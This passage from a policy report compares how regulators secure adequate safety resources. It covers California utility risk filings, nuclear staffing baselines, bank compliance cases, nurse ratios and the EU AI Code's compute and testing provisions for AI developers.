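Changes to risk models can also make measured progress appear or disappear. If a new model doubles the estimated danger of a line, the utility may seem to have made no progress after years of work. CPUC staff therefore proposed recalculating either current results with the original set-up or past results with the new model. CPUC accepted the principle but left it to later staff work to determine when a utility must do either.

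CPUC also postponed the start date and the penalties. Raphaelson had recommended enforcement that became tougher if problems continued. The utilities wanted a trial run before any enforcement. The Public Advocates Office answered that a trial would give them less reason to supply accurate data, and CPUC decided a trial was unnecessary. Until CPUC decides what happens to a company that misses its forecast, the most likely consequence is more difficulty in its next rate case.

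Utilities must now also show how the residual risk, which remains after all the work so far, has changed for each main risk since their first filing. Edison called any attempt to reconstruct the early years extremely hypothetical. TURN, the consumer group, supported the requirement because utilities often leave this history out of rate cases and give the impression that the need for spending has never been greater. It pointed out that utilities usually treat their most dangerous equipment first. The remaining risk is then often smaller and spread over more equipment, and removing it costs more per unit of risk.

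### Choosing work at several budget levels

Until 2025, a utility could present its preferred plan without showing what a smaller budget would cover. The California Public Utilities Commission now requires plans at four budget levels, from 85 to 100 percent of the utility's forecast cost, which lets commissioners see what would be lost with each cut.

TURN had suggested a simple way to approximate this, which was to include all the work the law requires and then fund optional work by benefit-cost ratio. The calculation covers all the main risks together, because money may do more good against gas leaks than against fires. TURN's *Opening Comments of The Utility Reform Network on Phase 4 Proposed Decision* (2025) gives the example of a company with three risks, where the calculation assigns a third of the money to each. If managers preferred a split of 40, 30 and 30 percent, they could present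 that plan too, but they would have to justify it.

The utilities opposed the requirement. Edison said it already presented its own plan and two alternatives. CPUC answered that Edison had not chosen those plans by how much risk they removed. PG&E objected to the staff's comparison with an investment portfolio because a utility can't install a fraction of a measure the way an investor can buy a fraction of a share. The Sempra companies said that legal mandates left them less choice than an investor has, and that one kind of safety risk could not simply be substituted for another. CPUC agreed that financial methods did not apply directly, but thought TURN's version could work without them.

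All four budget levels are percentages of what the utility requests, a weakness that CPUC did not fix. If a company needs $100 million but requests $120 million, the lowest level is $102 million, so none of the plans shows what $100 million would buy. TURN had wanted CPUC to choose the budget limits, but CPUC chose only the percentages, and the utility controls the amount they apply to.

### Who considered the customers' bills

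In 2024, wildfire prevention made up 27 percent of PG&E's total allowed revenue and 17 percent at Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. It cost a typical household about $250 to $490 a year.

Consumer advocates say the companies planned the work without considering whether customers could afford it. According to TURN's *Opening Comments of The Utility Reform Network on Workshop 2 Issues* (2025), Edison acknowledged that it had not considered affordability constraints when planning power line improvements for its 2025 rate case. CPUC staff called the answer "troubling". The Public Advocates Office reported that PG&E had not analysed the effect on bills when it chose measures for its 2024 risk filing. PG&E replied that CPUC had no requirement, guidance or approved method for such an analysis.

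PG&E's reply fairly describes the rules, but PG&E didn't need a rule to estimate how its plans would affect bills, and it has to forecast its revenue anyway. TURN's explanation is that utilities profit from capital projects at customers' expense, so they have little reason to limit them. Burying a line also benefits shareholders because the company no longer risks paying for a fire caused by careless tree trimming.

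This argument explains large requests better than it explains actual spending. TURN notes that once CPUC has set the budget, a company may profit by spending less. It could therefore ask for too much and then do too little, as Overland's figures roughly suggest PG&E did before San Bruno. TURN adds that the special accounts for recovering extra costs weaken the incentive to economise.

CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Revise the General Rate Case Plan* also opened a review of the rate case itself. Utility Dive mentions a requirement for utilities to track their actual rates of return against the forecast. Such a comparison would have revealed PG&E's extra $430 million much earlier.

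### Whether the cycle has worked

Some evidence suggests that the cycle changes spending. In its rate case for 2023 to 2026, PG&E asked to bury roughly 2,000 miles of power line. CPUC approved 1,230 miles, plus cheaper insulated wire on another 778. The parties had argued over the cost and risk reduction of each option, so the calculations at least shaped the debate. CPUC also ordered an annual report comparing the miles finished and the risk removed with the plan. But CPUC had cut utilities' requests long before it required risk scores, and it might have cut this one without them.

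There is much less evidence about the effect on risk. Wildfire spending rose after a series of deadly fires, and new laws and lawsuits would have raised it even without risk filings. Higher spending also doesn't show that the money went to the right places. CPUC staff examined how San Diego Gas & Electric gave extra weight to severe events in its 2025 risk filing. The Public Advocates Office quotes their conclusions that the weighting had no meaningful link to the underlying risk and mainly raised the benefit-cost ratios instead of helping the company decide what to do first. If the staff are right, the company's ranking looked rigorous but was partly a way to justify projects.

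### How much risk should remain

CPUC still has no maximum level of risk. Its staff proposed setting one through a forum of interested groups, who would agree on what Californians would accept. Nearly everyone who commented opposed this, including the utilities and TURN. Some doubted that such a group could represent the state, and others doubted that its members could agree. CPUC dropped the idea and left the question to its 2026 rulemaking.

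CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) sets out the questions now before the commission. CPUC has to choose between a fixed standard that every utility must meet and a more flexible framework. It will consider whether to cover only catastrophes, such as large wildfires and gas explosions, and whether to compare utility risks with everyday risks. It has also asked whether affordability should be a factor.

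In 2025, TURN opposed any tolerance standard. It argued that a household struggling with its bills cannot say how much risk it would accept until it knows the price, and that the plans at different budget levels already show the trade-off. This is a good objection to a single number chosen in advance. However, those plans show only what each sum would buy. Commissioners could still approve 85 percent one year and 100 percent the next without saying how much risk they were willing to leave in place.

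On 31 July 2026 the utilities submitted a survey of how other industries handle the question. Eleven days later, CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Directing Filing of Additional Information Within 10 Days* (2026) required them to file more. CPUC staff are due to publish a proposal on 16 November 2026, and the commission aims for a proposed decision in the last quarter of 2027, 17 years after the San Bruno pipeline explosion.

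### Britain's railway

Every five years, Britain decides in a single review what its railway infrastructure must achieve and how much money it will get. Ministers publish one document listing the results they want from Network Rail, the public company that owns the tracks, bridges and signals, and another stating the public money available. The Scottish government does this separately for Scotland. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), an independent regulator, then examines Network Rail's plans and judges whether the money is enough.

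If the ORR finds that the money isn't enough to deliver the ministers' list, it must tell the ministers, who can provide more money or ask for less. If the money still falls short, the ORR decides how much of the list Network Rail can reasonably deliver. California has no equivalent step, because the risk filing comes a year before anyone decides on revenue. The ORR also enforces railway safety law, so it knows what the law requires when it examines the budget. Safety duties still apply if ministers leave them off their list.

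The estimates can still be wrong when the two are set together. In the 2014 to 2019 period, the cost of electrification and other projects rose far beyond the original figures, and Network Rail postponed both upgrades and routine replacement of worn equipment. It began the current period, which runs from April 2024 to March 2029, with a £45.4 billion plan. Network Rail can move money between activities during the period, but it has to involve the ORR in significant changes. The ORR publishes an assessment of Network Rail's spending and performance each year.

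The Railways Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would put a new public body, Great British Railways, in charge of the infrastructure and most passenger trains. The government's plan keeps a five-year settlement for infrastructure but gives ministers the final decision, with the ORR as adviser. Ministers would set the demands, provide the money and decide whether the money covers the demands. The ORR could still point out a shortfall in public, but ministers would be freer to ignore it.

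### Security weaknesses in US federal agencies

US federal agencies keep a running list, called a plan of action and milestones, of the security weaknesses in their computer systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, set out the format in 2001. For each weakness, the agency lists the office responsible for fixing it, the resources needed, the steps to be taken and the planned completion date. A code links the system to its entry in the agency's budget request, so an official reading the request can look up the repairs it should fund.

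A risk review can inform a budget only if its cost estimates are meaningful. The Department of Homeland Security told its agencies to enter a nominal $50 when they could not estimate the cost of a repair. In annual evaluations in the 2010s, the department's inspector general still found entries below $50. A budget officer who adds up placeholders gets a meaningless total, although a placeholder is reasonable when someone first discovers a problem, and many repairs take only a few hours of staff time. These findings come from one department, so they don't show how common the problem is across government.

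New money also takes a long time to arrive. Agencies usually send their requests to OMB in September, about 13 months before the financial year begins. An agency that finds a weakness in October 2026 has just missed the request for the 2028 financial year. Its next request, in September 2027, is for money that becomes available in October 2028 if Congress approves it. An attacker could use the weakness at any time in those two years, so agencies pay for urgent repairs from their existing budgets and postpone something else.

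### The three designs compared

| | California's utilities | Britain's railway | US federal security plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A risk filing every four years, a year before the rate case | Required results and funds in one review every five years | A running list of weaknesses and a yearly budget request |
| Who can move money between reviews | The utility, which must report redirected safety money | Network Rail, with the ORR involved in significant changes | Agency managers, within limits set by Congress |
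| Who sees actual spending | CPUC and the public, the following year | The ORR and the public, each year | Mainly the agency's own finance staff |

Britain's design makes it hardest to demand a result without paying for it, because the ORR has to compare the required results with the available money before the period starts. Its weakness is that the period is long, so a wrong estimate in the first year can mean four years of postponed work. The federal lists can include a new weakness within days, but their standard format has a column for the resources an agency needs and none for the money it spends. An inspector can therefore see that a repair is late, but not whether the agency ever paid for it.

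California publishes the most detail about spending, but utilities make the spending decisions during the year and the CPUC finds out after the year ends. A utility that cancels its spring tree trimming to save money does not have to explain why until the following March or later, after the fire season the trimming was meant to prepare for.

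## Legal duties to provide adequate resources, and how they are enforced

California's regulator approves the sum a utility may collect for safety work. Many other regulators never see a budget. They require a company to have enough money and staff, let it decide how much is enough, and intervene if they think it has too little. Proving a shortfall before an accident happens is difficult. Aviation regulators make one executive accountable for both safety and money. Britain's nuclear regulator requires each company to list the posts it needs and justify the number. Regulators and prosecutors in US banking have relied more on examining a bank's past spending.

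### One person in charge of safety and money

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires US airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The *Safety Management Systems* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require each company to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over the operations the FAA has authorised, controls the money and staff those operations need, and keeps "ultimate responsibility" for their safety. Large airlines had to meet the current version of the rules by May 2025. Charter companies, air tour operators and many aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027.

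The rules give the accountable executive both control of the budget and responsibility for safety, which companies often separate. When they are separate, a safety director may be blamed for an accident she had no money to prevent, while a finance director can cut training and never have to explain the consequences. The accountable executive can't claim to have lacked either the money or the responsibility. The executive must also review safety performance regularly and order improvements where it is poor, so claiming not to have known about a long shortage of mechanics would amount to admitting a failure in that duty.

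None of these requirements specifies how much the company must spend. The executive must sign a safety policy containing "a clear statement about the provision of the necessary resources", but the company could still provide too little. In its guidance, the FAA (2025) goes further and tells inspectors that the accountable executive provides adequate resources. Inspectors check compliance during routine oversight by assessing how well the safety system performs, so they are more likely to detect a shortage from late audits or uninvestigated hazard reports than from the company's accounts.

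The regulator can also learn about problems from employees. Companies must let staff report hazards confidentially, and a manufacturer that both designs and builds an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. A factory worker's complaint about a shortage of inspectors could reach the FAA this way.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* also requires an airline to have "sufficient qualified management and technical personnel" and to fill certain posts full-time, including director of safety. An inspector can check in minutes whether the airline has a director of safety, but must judge whether the director has enough staff.

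European law has a similar role, the accountable manager. Under Regulation 965/2012, which covers airlines and other aircraft operators, this person must have "the authority for ensuring that all activities can be financed" and carried out as the rules require. If an airline's parent company can refuse to pay for pilot training, the airline's manager arguably lacks the authority the regulation requires, and the regulator could object before any pilot misses training.

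In both systems, the same person is usually responsible for both safety and profit. The rules make it harder to cut safety spending without anyone taking responsibility, but the executive may still decide to cut it. The rules also depend on staff reporting problems to the executive. At the hypothetical AI developer, a product launch took the testers' chips, though nobody had decided to break the board's rule. An accountable executive would have been at fault, but could have prevented the problem only if someone had reported the missing chip-hours in time.

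### Britain's Licence Condition 36

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors last updated in April 2026, sets out the condition on resources. The company must "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" to operate the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, and ONR can order it to halt a change.

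ONR judges staffing mainly through the nuclear baseline, a document in which the company lists the posts it needs for nuclear safety and shows that it has suitable people in them. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) calls it a formal expression of the "people safety case", by analogy with the safety case that engineers write for a reactor or a waste store. Preparing one is a substantial job, and the industry's guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), runs to 81 pages.

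The company first identifies the activities that could affect nuclear safety, including those whose effects would appear only years later, and then the roles they involve. It must include maintenance workers and people who write safety documents as well as supervisors, because they can also make dangerous mistakes. Staff at a distant headquarters are included if their work affects the site. One person may hold several roles if they have time for all of them and don't oversee an activity they also run.

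Next the company states how many people it needs and why. The calculation has to allow for holidays, sickness and training. Suppose a team has enough work for 10 engineers who are always present, but each engineer is available 80 percent of the time:

10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5, so the team needs 13 engineers

A manager who budgeted for 10 would fill every post on the list but still be a fifth short of the hours required. If someone will be away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk.

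A company may instead start from its present staff, but it must then explain to ONR, with evidence, how it knows they are enough. This requirement guards against basing each budget on the last one, which can carry an old shortage forward for years.

Finally, the company compares the people it needs with the competent people it has. If it has too few, it must have a temporary way to manage the risk and a believable plan to close the gap. It can recruit, move staff, bring in contractors, or reduce and delay work. The last option is important because a company that can't find enough engineers may have to do less work until it does.

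### Justifying the removal of a post

The baseline also gives the company something to measure cuts against. A manager who wants to remove a post first has to classify the change by the harm it could do if the company planned it badly or carried it out badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives examples in four categories:

| Category | Possible effect on nuclear safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
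| 1 | Major, on and perhaps beyond the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function important to safety |
| 2 | Significant, across much of the site | A large cut to a team with a safety role |
| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | A small cut to a team |
| 4 | Negligible or none | A cut to a team with little or no safety role |

For a significant change, the manager writes a justification that refers to the baseline, assesses the risk and lists what must be done before the post is removed. If the post holder is the only person who knows how to test a pump, for example, someone else must learn first. ONR advises consulting the staff concerned, because they often know things about their work that nobody has written down. Changes in the top two categories need approval from someone who fully understands the implications, usually a senior manager, and may also go to the company's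 nuclear safety committee.

The company then watches for signs that the cut was a mistake, such as more overtime or a growing maintenance backlog, which appear sooner than accidents do. Where the consequences could be serious, it may need to remain able to reverse the cut for a while.

A manager could avoid most of this by splitting a large cut into small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". Suppose a safety team of 20 loses two people at a time until 12 remain. Each step could pass as a minor change, although together they cut the team by 40 percent. Inspectors therefore check the company's register of changes for small changes that are parts of a larger one.

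ONR expects to rarely use its power to halt a change. The power probably still helps inspectors in ordinary discussions, because it gives companies a reason to settle objections before ONR issues a formal order.

### What inspectors found at Sellafield

Sellafield is a large site in north-west England where a publicly owned company stores and cleans up nuclear waste. ONR's inspections there show how it applies the condition. In November 2023, it found that the unit handling spent fuel had about 42 percent fewer reliability engineers than it needed, but about 90 percent of its plant engineer posts were filled (ONR, 2023). Reliability engineers deal with the ageing of equipment over many years, so the site could keep operating with too few of them while the risk slowly grew.

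The inspector also examined a reorganisation of the engineering team that served the unit. Too few members had attended the meeting to consider it, an important participant had objected strongly, and managers had made changes before anyone approved them. ONR rated the unit Amber, which meant the inspector would seek improvement.

Later inspections gave mixed results. In July 2025, ONR (2025) found enough people available to respond to an emergency, but still gave an Amber rating because Sellafield's method for setting minimum staffing was inconsistent and created a lot of paperwork. Three months later, ONR (2025) rated another part of the site Green. In 2026, ONR (2026) gave an Amber rating to a project to remove waste from an old silo, because its planning for staff and skills was not mature enough. ONR thought that weak long-term planning limited the company's ability to challenge "wider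 organisational priorities". Teams that can't forecast their staffing needs will find it harder to argue for those staff against other departments.

The 42 percent figure is strong evidence that a regulator can identify inadequate resources before an accident, but weaker evidence that it can get a shortage fixed. ONR had written to Sellafield about the number of engineers on the site before the inspector found the gap. Money may not have been the main obstacle, as experienced nuclear engineers are scarce.

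ONR looks at money much less directly. Its inspectors don't normally examine a company's finances. They watch for unfunded repairs, vacancies that last too long and late maintenance, then ask whether something other than a lack of money explains them. If the problem continues and money seems to be the cause, senior staff can review accounts and investment plans and, in rare cases, hire financial experts. ONR also says that a company keeps an "absolute responsibility" for nuclear safety even when another body controls its budget. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns Sellafield, controls its budget, so a shortage of public money would not excuse the company that runs the site from its duty.

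### The US Justice Department's questions

US law requires banks to have a programme against money laundering but does not set its budget. A bank that neglects the programme can face criminal charges, and prosecutors then have to judge how serious the neglect was. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which it last revised in September 2024, lists questions they may ask about any company under investigation. The answers can affect whether prosecutors bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and whether the company has to accept an outside monitor. Several concern resources:

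- Does the company have enough compliance staff to audit its work, analyse the results and act on them, and enough money for this?
- Has it ever refused a request for resources from these staff, and on what grounds?
- Can they get the data they need in good time?
- How do their technology and resources compare with those the company uses to make money?

The question about refused requests can produce useful evidence because it leads to documents. An email exchange in which a manager asks for ten more investigators and an executive offers two is hard to explain away later. However, executives could respond by discouraging managers from putting such requests in writing, and a compliance manager who expects a refusal may not bother to ask.

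The Justice Department added the comparison with the rest of the business in 2024, giving prosecutors a standard of adequacy that adjusts to the company's size and wealth. A bank that uses advanced software to find new customers would struggle to argue that it could afford only spreadsheets to detect criminals. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to compare the chips available for testing with those available for products. But a large difference would not prove neglect, since serving millions of users takes far more computing than most tests do.

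### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate programme against it. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and several regulators. One regulator also limited the size of its US retail banking business.

According to the Justice Department, senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget, from rising year to year even though the bank's profits and risks were growing. The bank spent less on preventing money laundering in 2021 than in 2018, while alerts about suspicious transactions accumulated. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not automatically monitor 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal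 networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

A flat budget can become less effective every year, even if it looks disciplined in the accounts. If a bank spends $100 million a year on checks and its transactions grow by 10 percent annually, after five years it will have 61 percent more transactions and 38 percent less money to check each one, before allowing for inflation. Better software might make up the difference, but TD Bank could not easily argue that it had, because the bank added no new ways of detecting suspicious patterns between 2014 and late 2022.

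The budget was only one cause of the crimes. Some employees took bribes, and others noticed obvious laundering without stopping it. Still, the plea shows that prosecutors can use a spending decision as evidence of guilt even when no law sets the required amount. This can take years. The bank's failures began around 2014, ten years before it pleaded guilty.

### Citibank's resource plan

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, tried to address resources earlier in the process at Citibank. In 2020 it fined the bank $400 million and ordered it to repair its risk management, data and internal controls. The work went slowly, and in July 2024 the OCC fined Citibank another $75 million and amended the order to require a "resource review plan". Under the plan, the bank had to determine every quarter whether it was giving the repairs enough resources to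 finish them on time and make them last.

This requirement addressed a weakness in the original order. A bank can promise dates for a long list of repairs without checking whether it has the staff to do them. The amendment made Citibank compare the work with its resources while there was still time to add more. The OCC required the bank to make the comparison and explain the result, but left the amount of resources unspecified, much as ONR does with the nuclear baseline.

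The OCC ended the amendment in December 2025, after about 17 months, but left the 2020 order in force. This suggests the OCC no longer considered the extra requirement necessary. Outsiders learned little about whether the plan had worked, because a bank's dealings with its supervisors are mostly confidential. They can't tell how many of the staff Citibank added were hired because of the plan, and how many it would have hired anyway after a second fine.

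### Resources in the EU's AI Code

The most detailed resource rules for AI developers are in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. In Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies promise that their management bodies will "oversee the allocation of resources to those who have been assigned responsibilities" for these risks. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". They have to include:

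- human resources;
- financial resources;
- access to information and knowledge; and
- computational resources.

Few rules on safety resources mention computing capacity, which the hypothetical developer's testers ran short of. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so in principle a company can't justify a small allocation by citing a tight budget.

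An appendix requires that testing teams have "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must also have enough staff and engineering support to find faults that make a model look less capable than it is. The Code treats at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. The hypothetical developer allowed three weeks (15 business days), so its schedule would have looked too short even with all the planned chips.

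The Code divides responsibility differently from aviation law. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors how risks are handled, and a board committee or similar body oversees it all. A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly. The monitoring executive is therefore freer to object than an accountable executive who is also responsible for profit. But the monitoring executive may not control any chips, so a complaint about missing chip-hours would have to go to the board or to the colleagues who took them.

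By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company may comply with the Act by means other than the Code (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, access models and order a company to recall them. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

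These powers enforce the Act, which contains no explicit duty to fund a safety team, so the Commission would probably have to connect a lack of resources to something the Act does require, such as proper testing. For a company that signed, the promise in Measure 8.2 should make that connection easier to argue.

The Commission also needs enough staff of its own. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected the obligations to apply to 5 to 15 companies and recommended that the unit responsible for AI safety grow to 100 people, or about seven per company at the upper end of that range. They also warned that the existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. An overworked regulator is unlikely to ask for records of chip use unless something has already gone wrong.

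### Other AI laws and promises

Five other measures differ in how far they cover resources. Sixteen companies made the first set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Three US states have passed laws. The most recent measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | How it reaches resources |
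|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Directly: companies promise "sufficient resources" to carry out their other commitments |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Only through what a developer writes in its own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Mainly through the developer's framework, as in California |
| Illinois's audit law | Law | Through shortages that an auditor finds |
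| White House accord | Voluntary | Indirectly, through internal controls and audits |

The Seoul wording is the clearest of the five but the hardest to enforce. Companies that signed do not have to report what they spend, and no regulator can make them prove that it is enough, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not require any level of resources. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, and a developer might choose to include a guaranteed amount of compute for testing. Failing to provide that compute could then break the law, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep specific amounts out of the framework.

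New York will create an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The department already requires banks to fund the systems that monitor their transactions for money laundering, so its staff have experience with a legal duty to provide adequate resources. But the RAISE Act does not apply the same duty to AI developers.

Audits could reveal resource shortages that aren't visible from a company's published framework. If the framework promises certain tests, an auditor can ask whether staff finished them and, if not, whether the reason was a lack of chips or something else.

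The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The committee could ask management to compare the safety team's needs with its resources every quarter, as Citibank had to. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and published accounts of it do not mention a minimum for money, staff or compute.

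### Whether "adequate" means anything before a failure

Critics of these duties can argue that nobody knows what "adequate" means until something goes wrong. TD Bank's executives kept the budget flat for years, and each year they could have claimed it was enough. A vague duty also gives honest managers little help, because a safety director who asks for 20 staff can't point to a rule that requires 20, and the finance director can reply that 15 would be adequate.

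A fixed figure would be easier to enforce but would soon be wrong. Suppose a regulator required every developer to give its testers 400,000 chip-hours per model. If the next model could work on much longer tasks, proper tests might need 1.2 million, and a company could comply while supplying only a third of that. If researchers instead found a method that needed only 40,000, the company would have to waste the other 360,000 or break the rule. Legislators set fixed numbers in some fields where the work changes more slowly, such as hospital staffing.

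Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, avoids much of this difficulty. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement* describes licence conditions as "generally non-prescriptive" and says they set goals for the company to meet. But as ONR applies Licence Condition 36, the company must set its own staffing figure and justify it. The inspector at Sellafield could report a 42 percent shortage of engineers because there was already a figure for how many the unit needed. The company can revise its figure when the work changes, as long as it justifies the revision.

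A company could set its estimate too low. ONR's inspectors can challenge the reasoning because they know a good deal about how nuclear sites work and can compare several of them. Officials who oversee AI developers have less experience, and the tests change quickly. At first, these officials might have to accept estimates that they would later recognise as too low. Even a low estimate would stop managers from cutting further without an explanation.

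Before testing each major model, an AI developer could write a similar baseline that lists the tests, the people and chip-hours each one needs, and the reasons for the estimates. Comparing the invented developer's baseline with its scheduling records would have revealed the missing chip-hours. The EU Code requires companies to keep records of their main decisions on systemic risk and give them to the Commission on request, but it doesn't expressly require them to record planned and delivered compute side by side. If companies did so, the Commission could ask for both figures while the tests were still running.

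## Minimum staffing, reserved sums and fixed shares

To avoid arguments about what is adequate, a regulator can set the quantity in advance. It can require a minimum number of qualified people on duty, a sum that the company must spend on a named purpose, or a fixed percentage of a larger budget.

| Rule | What it controls | What the organisation still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing | How many qualified people are present at a given time | How much support they have, and what else they must do |
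| Reserved sum | How much money goes to a purpose by a deadline | What the money buys |
| Fixed share | The division of a budget, or of compute, between safety and other work | Which work counts as safety, and often how to calculate the total |

Minimum staffing is tied most closely to the work itself, because it requires people to be in place. A company can meet a spending rule by buying software that nobody uses. A fixed share grows with the company, whereas a reserved sum that looked large when a regulator set it may be trivial after five years of growth.

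### Reactor operators on every shift

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, responded with several new rules, including one published in July 1983 that sets a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

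Inspectors can measure how long a breach of this rule lasts. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes one at the Byron plant in Illinois on 14 October 1993, when one reactor was at full power and the other was shut down. The senior engineer in charge of the control room handed over to a shift foreman and went on a routine tour. The foreman then left to look into an equipment problem, and for about 22 minutes no senior operator was in the room. The remaining operators noticed only when a colleague contacted the control room to speak to a senior operator. The breach came from a careless handover, so having more staff would not have prevented it. The NRC also recorded a case at another plant in which a supervisor stepped out for about 40 seconds.

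The numbers suit the reactors of 1983. Newer designs rely more on automation and may need smaller or different crews, so the NRC has written guidance for judging requests for exemption. For some new designs, US federal regulations replace the fixed table with a requirement that applicants submit a staffing plan and support it with an analysis of how people will do the work. This approach resembles Britain's nuclear baseline. It should fit an unusual reactor better than the 1983 table does, but inspectors will need more expertise to tell whether a plan provides too few staff.

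### Nurse ratios in California

In 1999, California passed the first US law requiring minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, which took effect in 2004. A nurse on a general medical or surgical ward may have at most five patients (six in the first year), and a nurse in intensive care at most two. Hospitals must meet the ratios at all times, including meal breaks.

Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) surveyed nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania two years after the law took effect. Californian nurses on medical and surgical wards had about two fewer patients each than those in the other two states. They estimated that if the other states had matched California's ratios on surgical wards, New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6 percent fewer. But the study compared states at one point in time, so something else about better-staffed hospitals might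 explain the difference.

Most research on nurse numbers has this limitation. The overview *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a 2014 review of 35 studies, which found strong evidence that deaths and falls are more common where there are fewer nurses. Almost all of the studies looked at a single point in time. *Patient outcomes and cost savings associated with hospital safe nurse staffing legislation* (Lasater, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) likewise used differences between Illinois hospitals to estimate that a legal limit of four patients per nurse would have prevented about 1,600 deaths in a year.

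Cook and colleagues (2012) instead followed Californian hospitals before and after the law. Hospitals that had been below the new standard improved their staffing, but their patient safety did not improve relative to the other hospitals. The study measured only pressure sores and deaths after treatable complications, so it could have missed other benefits, but it is a better test of the law than a comparison between states.

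The law may also have led hospitals to cut other jobs. Chapman and colleagues (2009) interviewed 23 leaders at 12 Californian hospitals, who reported that support staff had been cut and that patients waited in emergency departments because wards had no nurse free to take them. They did not believe that the ratios had improved care. The sample is small, and these leaders had to find and pay the extra nurses, which may have influenced their view. Still, a ratio that counts only nurses allows a hospital to save money by cutting other staff. Nurses may then spend the time gained from having fewer patients on tasks their assistants used to do, such as making beds.

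### Queensland's comparison of hospitals

Queensland, in Australia, provided a better test because its ratios applied to some public hospitals and not others. From July 2016, medical and surgical wards in 27 hospitals had to average one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared these hospitals with 28 outside the law, before the change and two years later. They had records for more than 200,000 patients in each period and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Queensland Health slides show that the adjustment used 17 indicators, such as cancer and diabetes.

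Staffing improved, mostly in the hospitals covered by the law. Thirty-six of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. Thirty of these had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the change, and 21 did afterwards.

| | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of dying within 30 days | Down 11 percent | Up 7 percent, which could be chance |
| Odds of readmission | No change | Up 6 percent |
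| Length of stay | Down more | Down less |

McHugh and colleagues estimated that the policy prevented 145 deaths. The extra nurses cost about A$33 million over two years, and shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$69 million. Most of that saving is the value of freed beds, which a hospital would normally fill with other patients, so its accounts would not show the full A$69 million.

The state chose which hospitals to include, and those hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. Part of the gap in deaths also comes from the comparison hospitals getting slightly worse. But the study found that mortality fell more where staffing rose more, which suggests that the extra nurses made a difference. Queensland is good evidence that a minimum can work, though it may not always, given what happened in California.

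### Boeing's $455 million

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA, the US aviation regulator, about software that affected the aircraft's flight controls. In January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to postpone prosecution, but in May 2024 it decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme.

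The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) set out a new deal. Boeing would plead guilty, serve three years' probation and spend at least $455 million in that time on compliance, quality and safety. The department described this as a yearly average about 75 percent above what Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance programme in 2024. That implies the following planned spending:

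$455 million ÷ 3 = $152 million a year, and $152 million ÷ 1.75 = $87 million

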